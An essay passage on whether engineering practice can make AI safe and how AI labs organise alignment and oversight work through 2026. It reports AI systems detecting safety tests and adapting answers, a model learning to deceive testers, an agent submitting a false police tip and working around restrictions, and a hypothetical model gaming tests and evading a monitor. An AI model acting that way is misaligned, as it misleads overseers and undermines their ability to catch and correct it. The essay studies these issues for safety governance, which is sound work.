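Later in October, LeCun spoke at an event in Seoul, covered by 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that AI development with proper safety standards is safer than building jets, and that AI evolves gradually in many fields, so no system will suddenly appear and take over. The condition about standards matters, given that American factory boilers had no common design rules until 1915.

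LeCun also thinks today's language models are the wrong design. In a conversation published in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he said machines will eventually match humans in every domain, but only after a few conceptual breakthroughs. He expects people to remain the machines' "boss". According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he believes future systems will have guardrails that make them safe by construction.

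This last idea fits poorly with LeCun's conclusion, because deciding in advance which objectives to build into a system, and making sure it can't evade them, is alignment research. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes says LeCun's proposed design might lead to a controllable AI, but only if someone first solves a hard problem with the module that determines what the system seeks and avoids.

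### Achiam's complaint and Byrnes's reply

Joshua Achiam, who became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, draws a different lesson from engineering. He counts himself among the people worried about existential risk. In 2021 he wrote that their "wholesale rejection of safety best practices from other fields" was one of the dumbest mistakes that smart people had ever made. A year later he called for a specification of how an AI system should behave, with hundreds of pages on particular uses and acceptable error rates.

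LeCun thinks the danger is exaggerated, while Achiam thinks it is real and that other engineers already know much of what to do about it.

Byrnes answers Achiam in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can do whatever a capable person can. From 2015 to 2021 Byrnes was a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. He did early design studies and doesn't claim to be an expert on reliability, but he saw how the others worked:

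- They knew exactly what the device had to do, and the heat, vibration and other conditions it would meet.
- They had models that predicted its performance from the properties of its parts.
- They ran tests that produced a lot of measurements, and compared these with the models to find anything the models had missed.
- They checked every stage of construction, and investigated faults and near misses.

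The solar instrument worked the first time, although nobody could test it in the Sun's atmosphere beforehand. This is a counterexample to LeCun's view, because the engineers succeeded by understanding the device well enough to predict how it would behave in a new environment.

Byrnes then asks how anyone would do this for an AGI that founds and runs a company by itself. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have given him instructions for running a cloud computing business, because no such business existed. An AGI in his position would be valuable because it would do things nobody had thought to specify.

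Byrnes thinks the hard part is getting the AGI to obey reliably, even if the specification only has to say what it must not do, such as break the law. He doesn't think a longer specification would help, because an AGI that follows the letter of the rules will find loopholes however many pages there are, and one that follows their spirit would need only a line telling it not to do bad things.

An airliner's specification sets limits without listing every flight, and engineers can work out from the parts whether the aircraft will stay within them. Nobody can yet do that calculation for a neural network, so Achiam's plan is missing the understanding needed to enforce a specification more than the specification itself.

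Byrnes still considers engineering practices the bare minimum for getting something to work the first time in a new situation. He thinks AGI will have to work the first time, because people may not get a second try once many such systems can act freely, invent things and entrench their own power. He therefore directs Achiam's criticism at OpenAI and its rivals, which he says are racing to build something they can't engineer to that standard.

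Several readers of Byrnes's post objected. One pointed out that labs already write enormous specifications for their chatbots, on topics from bioweapons to medical advice, so Achiam's approach looks natural to anyone judging by current systems. Another suggested aiming for high reliability on narrow tasks, as car makers do without solving every problem cars cause. Byrnes replied that a car can be 99.99 percent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and useless at speed in cold rain.

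A third reader proposed treating a data centre full of AI systems like an institution whose unreliable staff check one another's work. But copies of one model have the same training and probably many of the same faults, so they would often miss each other's mistakes, just as an engineer who checks a bridge design using the designer's own spreadsheet can miss the errors in it.

### The fan blade and the safety engineers

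Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, compare AI labs with aviation on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect" quotes an American accident report on a fan blade that broke off in a Boeing 737's engine in April 2018, when debris killed a passenger.

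Investigators traced the break to a fatigue crack at the blade's root. They found that the metal met its specification and that the blade had flown 32,636 cycles. They compared it with a blade that had failed in 2016 after 38,152 cycles, and with 15 other cracked blades found on engines of the same type. Yudkowsky and Soares say AI companies, by contrast, answer warning signs with vague reassurance.

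Aviation failures are better understood than AI failures, since an investigator can examine the cracked blade, but usually nobody can identify the part of a model that made it lie. The difference in effort is exaggerated. The o3 study by Apollo and OpenAI was careful work, and *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of a model that had failed its safety tests. Aviation's thoroughness also has limits, since the fatal failure came 20 months after the first blade broke.

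Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that nobody, however careful, could build superhuman AI safely with anything like current methods. The fan blade example shows only how much more investigators know about engines than about AI, which does not support this claim.

Some people with safety or engineering backgrounds make a more practical complaint. David Robinson, the OpenAI employee in Constantin's article, led transparency work on the safety team and resigned in October 2026. He wrote that the company had "thrived by trial and error" but that this no longer works. He argued that labs should learn from nuclear plants, where layers of backup keep one mistake from causing a disaster, and that AI companies don't know how to do this but other people do.

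Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, dismisses talk of superintelligence as science fiction and also finds engineering discipline lacking. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that many of the worried young people at AI companies aren't really engineers and have never built products for real users. Their inexperience might explain some of the alarm, but it doesn't show whether the alarm is justified.

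A former reliability engineer at ExxonMobil gives the most detailed version in MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025). MIRI is the later name of Yudkowsky's institute, so the author is hardly a typical safety engineer. In the author's old field, staff estimate how likely an accident is and how bad it would be, then decide whether the risk is acceptable. Some of the author's benchmarks are:

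- largest single risk a well-run refinery routinely accepts: about a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death per year
- NASA's limit for a crewed mission: a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew
- limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the first atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere: 3 in 1,000,000
- median estimate of human extinction from AI in a 2023 survey of experts: 5 to 10 percent

Five percent is about 17,000 times Compton's limit. The comparison is rough, as the author admits, because the survey covers a whole field over an unstated period. It also compares opinions with refinery figures based on decades of equipment failures. More usefully, the author asks labs to publish their residual risk, the risk they think remains after all their precautions. In December 2025 the author knew of no major lab that had done so.

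Others want to shift attention away from the model. Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center who attended a workshop on Leveson's STAMP method, argues, according to the Center's summary, that "AI safety" wrongly treats AI as a whole system when it is a component of one, and that engineers should build systems around it that stay safe. LeCun's criticism of leaky sandboxes also concerns the system around the model. Labs can use this approach now because it needs no theory of what goes on inside a network, but it gets harder as models become better at finding holes in the systems around them.

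### Does AI meet the conditions for learning from accidents?

Boilers, bridges and jets became safer partly because engineers could learn from failures. That learning depended on several conditions, and AI in 2026 meets some much better than others.

Learning from failures works only if people survive them, and so far they mostly have with AI. Hugging Face survived a break-in by OpenAI's agents, and a chatbot that flatters its users can be withdrawn in days. Airliners usually survived engine failures too, which is why engines improved with so few deaths. LeCun and Byrnes disagree about whether AI failures will stay this mild.

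Someone also has to notice the failure. A crew notices at once when an engine fails over the Atlantic, but an AI failure can take longer to detect. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it did little harm, but detecting and reporting it took two months. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

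The reliability engineer writing for MIRI would call the tip a hidden failure. A flat tyre is an evident failure because the driver feels it, while a flat spare stays hidden until someone needs it. Training can turn evident failures into hidden ones, because a model penalised for deceiving its testers may learn to deceive them better. According to AIAIAI.FYI's news digest *AI safety*, OpenAI has stated that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, which aircraft don't do when they are inspected.

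Frequency is less of a problem, at least for small failures. Users find new jailbreaks all the time, and each one gives developers something to study. But small failures help prevent a large one only if they share its causes, as near misses with mountains did. The police tip may be useful in this way. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that in most of the incidents it found, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A more capable model with the same habit could do much more damage.

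AI clearly does not meet the condition that designs change slowly. Jets have kept much the same layout for decades, while labs have overhauled their training methods in four years. Robinson described OpenAI as sprinting "from one launch to the next". LeCun himself forecasts that human-level AI will need a new design. If he is right, much of what engineers learn from today's language models may not apply to human-level AI, which further weakens his analogy.

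Labs have only partly established a stable statement of what an AI system should do. They have long written specifications for chatbots, but these keep growing and mostly describe behaviour in words, without the measurable tolerances that Achiam wanted. Developers often can't say in advance what the right action would be for an agent that works alone for days. Even a precise requirement can be wrong, as Boeing's was for MCAS.

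Investigators need access too. The NTSB could examine the broken fan blade and compare it with others from the same type of engine. After the police tip, Anthropic investigated its own model. Outside evaluators such as Apollo depend on what a lab agrees to share. But investigators who do get access to a model have an advantage over those with a wrecked aircraft, because they can test the model in the same situation a thousand times, changing one detail each time, without hurting anyone.

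### Where trial and error can work

Trial and error can work when people notice the failure, can still correct the system afterwards and can withstand the harm. Flattery, wrong answers, most jailbreaks and agents that misuse websites meet these conditions, even if some cause serious harm before people fix them. So LeCun is probably right about most of what goes wrong with AI today.

Learning from errors can't work for a failure that removes the chance to correct it, such as an AI system taking lasting control or helping someone start a pandemic that kills a large share of humanity. It also works badly when a model behaves well until misbehaving would succeed, because tests then produce no errors to learn from.

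Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous fault. If the fault would show up in 1 percent of tests, the chance that a faulty model passes 500 tests is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent. After 500 passes, the probability of a fault falls from 10 percent to less than 0.1 percent. But if the model can recognise tests and hides the fault in all of them, the probability is still 10 percent after a million passes.

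Gradual progress doesn't solve this by itself. Byrnes compares relying on it to worrying that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere and testing one at a tenth of full power, then one at a fifth. The analogy is a little unfair, since measurements from small explosions could improve a physicist's calculation for the large one, but only if the physicist has a theory that can use them, as the Manhattan Project's physicists did.

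History offers little direct guidance on the most extreme harms. Some people conclude that nobody should build systems that could cause them yet, while others would go ahead with better engineering. Miotti (2026) argues for a ban in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, and the reliability engineer at MIRI also favours an international halt.

### What would settle it

LeCun's case would be much stronger if fixes carried over from one generation of models to the next. Researchers could test this by applying the fixes that worked on one model, unchanged, to its successor and counting how many still worked. A high success rate across several generations, including a large change in design, would suggest that AI is improving the way jets did. His argument also depends on companies stopping when a test goes badly. OpenAI's shelved launch is encouraging, but it is a single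 example.

A lab could test Achiam's proposal on a smaller scale. It could write a detailed specification for one use, such as an agent that handles refunds, predict from its tests how often the agent will break the rules, and compare the prediction with how often it does so in service. Accurate predictions, especially in situations the testers hadn't thought of, would weaken Byrnes's objection for that kind of system, but they would provide much less evidence about an AI that runs a company.

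Byrnes, Yudkowsky and Soares have a harder task because they can't demonstrate an irreversible failure before it happens, but they can still make testable predictions. If they are right, methods that work on weaker models should stop working as models become more capable, and models should increasingly behave differently when they believe nobody is testing them. OpenAI's report that newer models detect safety tests fits the second prediction, though it doesn't show that any of them would try to take control.

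The safety engineers need to show that their methods find hazards in AI systems that the labs' own tests miss. A STAMP analyst would ask what happens if an agent with internet access submits a form when it shouldn't. That question leads quite directly to something like the false police tip, but the connection is easy to make after the incident. A fairer trial would give the analysts an agent before release, record the hazards they predict and see which ones occur.

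## How AI labs organise alignment work, 2015 to December 2026

Finding a hazard in a model helps only if someone at the lab with the power to act learns of it in time. Labs have tried to arrange this with separate safety teams, safety staff inside the teams that build models, committees that approve releases, and outside evaluators. Most have used several of these at once and changed the mix often.

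### OpenAI and the Superalignment team

OpenAI began hiring safety researchers soon after its founding in December 2015. Around the end of 2020, several of them left with Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and founded Anthropic. Lawfare reports that Amodei feared OpenAI did not take the downsides of AI seriously enough.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead the work on InstructGPT. OpenAI gave them four years to solve the main technical problems and promised them 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured.

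OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He wanted the company to put much more effort into preparing for its next generations of models. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Fortune reported that the team never received the 20 percent of computing power it had been promised. NASA's safety offices had a similar weakness, since much of their money came from the programmes they oversaw.

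Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, thought the closure was probably healthy. In *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'* (2024), he argued that a separate safety team tends to become an internal regulator. Engineers then treat it as an opponent and discount even its legitimate warnings. The team also sees only parts of a complex system, so it can miss whole classes of risk. He pointed out that OpenAI had no "Supercapabilities" team because making AI smarter was everyone's job, and he wanted alignment to be everyone's job too. He still considered some central oversight essential.

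Ball's history is weaker than his argument. Engineers warned of the problems behind the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents, while the safety staff were absent or said little. Ball instead writes that safety teams raised the problems and NASA ignored them. Like Ball, the board that investigated the *Columbia* accident wanted safety staff to have more contact with engineering, but it also wanted them to be more independent.

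One of Ball's readers objected that Superalignment was a research project on how to align and interpret powerful models, not a watchdog, and that a different OpenAI team policed the company's products. This seems right, and it makes Ball's remedy riskier, because a product team has little reason to study a model that nobody has built yet, even if it has good reason to stop this year's chatbot flattering people.

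OpenAI also created a Safety Advisory Group under its Preparedness Framework of December 2023. This group of employees reviews evidence of dangerous abilities and advises management, which makes the decisions. In September 2024 the board made its Safety and Security Committee independent of management, with Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured a stronger power for this committee, which can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

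Meanwhile more of the separate teams closed. In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded a team that studied its readiness for AGI, and in February 2026 it disbanded Joshua Achiam's mission alignment team. The mergers of July and August 2026 then brought safety staff closer to the researchers. That is roughly what Ball recommended, with a part-time committee of directors as the central check.

### Anthropic's officer and trustees

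Anthropic has kept separate research teams for alignment, interpretability and safeguards. Leike joined in May 2024 to lead alignment research. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since September 2023, sets out what it must do as its models become more dangerous.

The 2025 version of the policy left release decisions to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) names Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, as the current officer. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust rank above them. The trust has no financial stake in the company and elects some of its directors.

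Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It now publishes regular Risk Reports, in which it estimates the overall risk and the marginal risk, meaning the risk its models add to what other companies' models already create. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any decision to go ahead that is based partly on marginal risk. The extra approval is sensible, because a company in a race is tempted to argue that others will do it anyway. Boiler makers who kept using lap joints could have made the same argument. In April, Anthropic let the Trust request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

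In its 186-page Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its misuse classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". AI/TLDR's *Daily Digest* (2026) adds that the company had an internal model more capable than its best released one and no plans to release it.

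### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

DeepMind had a technical safety team years before Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023. In early 2024 Google DeepMind grouped its safety researchers into a larger organisation for safety and alignment. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, plans for dealing with a dangerous AI ability go to internal councils made up of company staff, such as the AGI Safety Council.

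Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to its generative AI product group. Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, experts inside and outside the company assess a model, and senior managers then decide how to proceed. Meta promised not to release a model it judged "high" risk and to stop developing one it judged "critical".

xAI published a Risk Management Framework in August 2025. It assigns "risk owners" to particular hazards and sets numerical limits, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted information in tests. Such a limit is clear and easy to check, but a model that recognises the test could meet it without being safe.

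Outsiders have seen less of xAI than of the other labs. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR lists those four and Amazon, but not xAI, as its partners in such assessments.

### Who can delay a release

| Lab | Who can delay a release | To whom they answer | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
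| OpenAI | management, or the Safety and Security Committee | the non-profit's board | shelved a launch in 2026 after failed safety tests |
| Anthropic | chief executive and responsible scaling officer | the board, part of which the Trust elects | paused general release of new frontier models in November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | management, advised by internal councils | Google's management | stopped Gemini drawing people in 2024, after launch |
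| Meta | senior managers | Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes | no well-known case |
| xAI | management and risk owners | its owner, SpaceX, since February 2026 | restricted image editing in January 2026, after launch |

OpenAI's committee has the clearest power to overrule management, but it learns about models mainly from people who report to management. FAA engineers had the same difficulty when Boeing's documents described a weaker MCAS than the one Boeing installed. The shelved launch shows that OpenAI will sometimes stop a product, but the committee may not have forced that decision.

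Google and xAI acted after the public had seen the problems. Google's image generator had put people of the wrong race into historical scenes, and xAI's chatbot Grok had made sexualised pictures of real people. A company can fix failures like these by withdrawing the feature, but that doesn't work when the failure is irreversible.

Power over releases also doesn't cover a model's use inside the company. Anthropic's staff can use a new model long before customers can, and may use it to build the next one. A committee that meets before launch would have no control over that use unless the lab also requires approval for it.

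### Anthropic's training delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of a model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for slower development across the industry and listed steps the company had taken itself, including this delay. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei wanted time to improve security and alignment and that no particular incident prompted the delay.

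Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes how the company moved more than 100 technical employees to work such as alignment. They came from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models). Under the main-job rule, these mainstream engineers became safety specialists when they moved, and they brought recent knowledge of how the company trains its models.

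It is less clear who decided on the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement, which begins "We recently decided" and names no person or committee. So outsiders can't tell whether McCandlish, the board or the Trust asked for the delay, approved it or only heard about it. It is also unclear who will judge in January whether alignment and security are good enough, whereas SUBSAFE requires named officials to sign off on a submarine's safety.

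Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) welcomed the essay but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Both could be right, since a six-week delay can set a company back considerably against its rivals while barely slowing the field.

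The delay is still notable because Anthropic gave up time to competitors eleven days after selling shares to the public, whereas the *Thresher*'s shipyard cut short its tests to keep to a schedule. There was also some precedent, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a run of incidents earlier in the year (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*).

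### Two resignations and a call to leave

Some safety-minded staff had already concluded that they could not change the labs from inside. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put his personal estimate of the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, though he considered the risk from current models low.

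David Robinson, who had advocated nuclear-style safeguards, left OpenAI soon afterwards and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 8, 2026), Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, urged safety-minded employees to quit. Amodei makes the opposite case in his November essay. He argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI, and that careful companies can get the others to raise their standards. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the firms they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those firms become much more interested in the practice.

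This theory of adoption through the job market rests on Amodei's own experience of hiring. If it's true, leaving can work in the same way, provided people say why they left and the lab has trouble replacing them. But the lab also loses their knowledge. The departure of experienced staff helped weaken the shuttle programme, and an outside evaluator can't easily replace someone who knows where the training data came from.

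### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit evaluator, has reviewed Anthropic several times, on changing terms. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating AI research. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had the right to veto that review but removed nothing.

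On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a team of six working in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Anthropic gave up its veto over the team's conclusions but can still require it to leave out some sensitive details.

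METR's largest assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and ran from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time and included about fifteen interviews. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. The evaluators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training data on computing power and the company's forecasts. They neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

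Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI was contributing much, if AI is plausibly the cause. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's published August report put the speed-up from AI below that level. The private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below 2 and the comment that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

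In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, which is 1.5 percent short of the threshold of two. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

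Most of METR's team estimated that progress on well-specified tasks in October was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought it showed that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in its amended S-1 securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models.

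Readers can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the missing material includes the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check, but argued that the details could help other labs go faster.

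Gyges (2026) had already argued, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and METR shares a research centre with some lab staff. An accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit. Gyges also thinks METR's team is too small, and points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

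The November reviews weaken part of that argument, because METR published a finding that the company had not volunteered, weeks before the company's shares went on sale. The rest still stands, because METR, like the NTSB, can criticise but can't issue orders, and it lacks the NTSB's legal right to evidence.

### Proposals for a better arrangement

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, borrowed a scheme from banking in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI* (2023). For an AI lab it works roughly like this:

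- Research and product teams manage the risks that their own work creates.
- Risk and safety teams advise them, monitor them and challenge their decisions.
- Internal auditors check whether everyone else is doing this properly, and report to the board.

Schuett has argued separately that frontier labs need auditors in particular. An auditor could help without solving alignment. For example, finding Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap mainly required somebody to check that a safeguard covered what it was supposed to cover.

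However, many banks already had three lines of defence before the financial crisis of 2008. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission found that the model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security", because responsibilities were blurred and risk staff lacked the status to challenge the people making money.

Others want labs to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Clymer and three colleagues (2024) described four arguments a lab could make: that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls around it would prevent one, that it could cause one but can be trusted not to, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument gets harder to make as models become more capable, and the third needs methods that don't exist yet.

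A safety case puts the burden of proof on the builder, which would have helped the engineers who had to prove that *Columbia* was in danger. But it can become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found its safety case full of errors, largely because the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

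Cotra's more basic worry about verification and auditing is that companies don't yet make standard claims about loss of control that anyone could confirm or refute. This is less of a problem for security or misuse filters, which auditors can test with known attacks.

Labs could also adopt a version of the independent technical authority that the *Columbia* accident board recommended for NASA. A group of engineers, funded by the lab's board and not responsible for launch dates, would set the alignment requirements and decide on every exception. This would be harder at a lab than at NASA, which could specify what a booster joint had to do, because labs still struggle to write measurable requirements for alignment.

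Such a group would also need computing power to run its own tests, as Leike's experience shows. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak proposes always giving a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of computing power to safety research, monitoring and safeguards. A lab would find it harder to take back a share that an outside auditor could measure than to break a promise.

### Legal duties in the EU and California

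Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, test their models and report serious incidents. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require the company to restrict or withdraw a model.

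A voluntary code of practice, drafted by experts in 2025, explains how to comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign it must say who oversees, manages, monitors and independently checks each major risk, which is close to Schuett's scheme. In many cases they must also bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act.

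California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. It doesn't require outside audits or let the state block a release, and fines are capped at $1 million per violation, a small sum for these companies.

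Both laws mostly hold companies to assessments that the companies write themselves. Amodei wants Congress to go further by requiring tests by the government or by organisations it licenses, and by creating a power to block the training or release of models whose safeguards have fallen behind. His proposals would give people outside the labs part of the decision to stop.

### One hazard in three organisations

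A hypothetical case shows what these arrangements could change. A lab is training a model to write software, and in 500 of every 10,000 attempts the model games the tests, for example by writing code that recognises the test and prints the expected answer. A monitoring program flags 400 of those 500 attempts, or 80 percent.

In the embedded organisation, a safety engineer on the training team sees the flags the same day. The team penalises every attempt the monitor catches and carries on training. Soon the monitor flags only eight attempts in 10,000, which suggests about ten real cases:

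8 ÷ 0.80 = 10

But the model has learned to cheat in ways the monitor misses, and it actually cheats in 300 attempts. The engineer has no second monitor and no reason to look for one, since the test scores are excellent and the team's success depends on them. Nobody outside the team hears about the problem.

The separate organisation learns of the cheating later. Its safety team receives the nearly finished model three weeks before launch, without the training records. The model detects that many of the team's tests are tests and behaves well in them, so the team might miss the cheating entirely. Suppose instead that the team obtains the records and runs a monitor that was not used in training. This monitor catches half of the cheating, flagging 150 attempts, and the team asks for six weeks to retrain the model. The head of product may launch anyway if the team can only advise. If the team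 has a veto, it can stop the launch but may not know enough about the training to suggest a fix.

In the mixed organisation, the embedded engineer must record the first 400 flags in a log that the separate team can read. That team keeps its own monitor out of training and finds the 150 cases within days, while the builders can still easily change the tests. An officer who doesn't answer to the head of product decides whether to continue, and an outside evaluator can also read the log.

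This lab has the best chance, but it can still fail. If both monitors are versions of the same model, they may miss the same problems, as two engineers with the same wrong theory of bridges would. The embedded engineer may decide that the first flags are too ordinary to record. The officer may grant exceptions for one launch after another, until they are as routine as NASA's waivers. If the officer has authority only over releases, the lab could hold the model back from customers while its own staff use it to write the tests for the next one.
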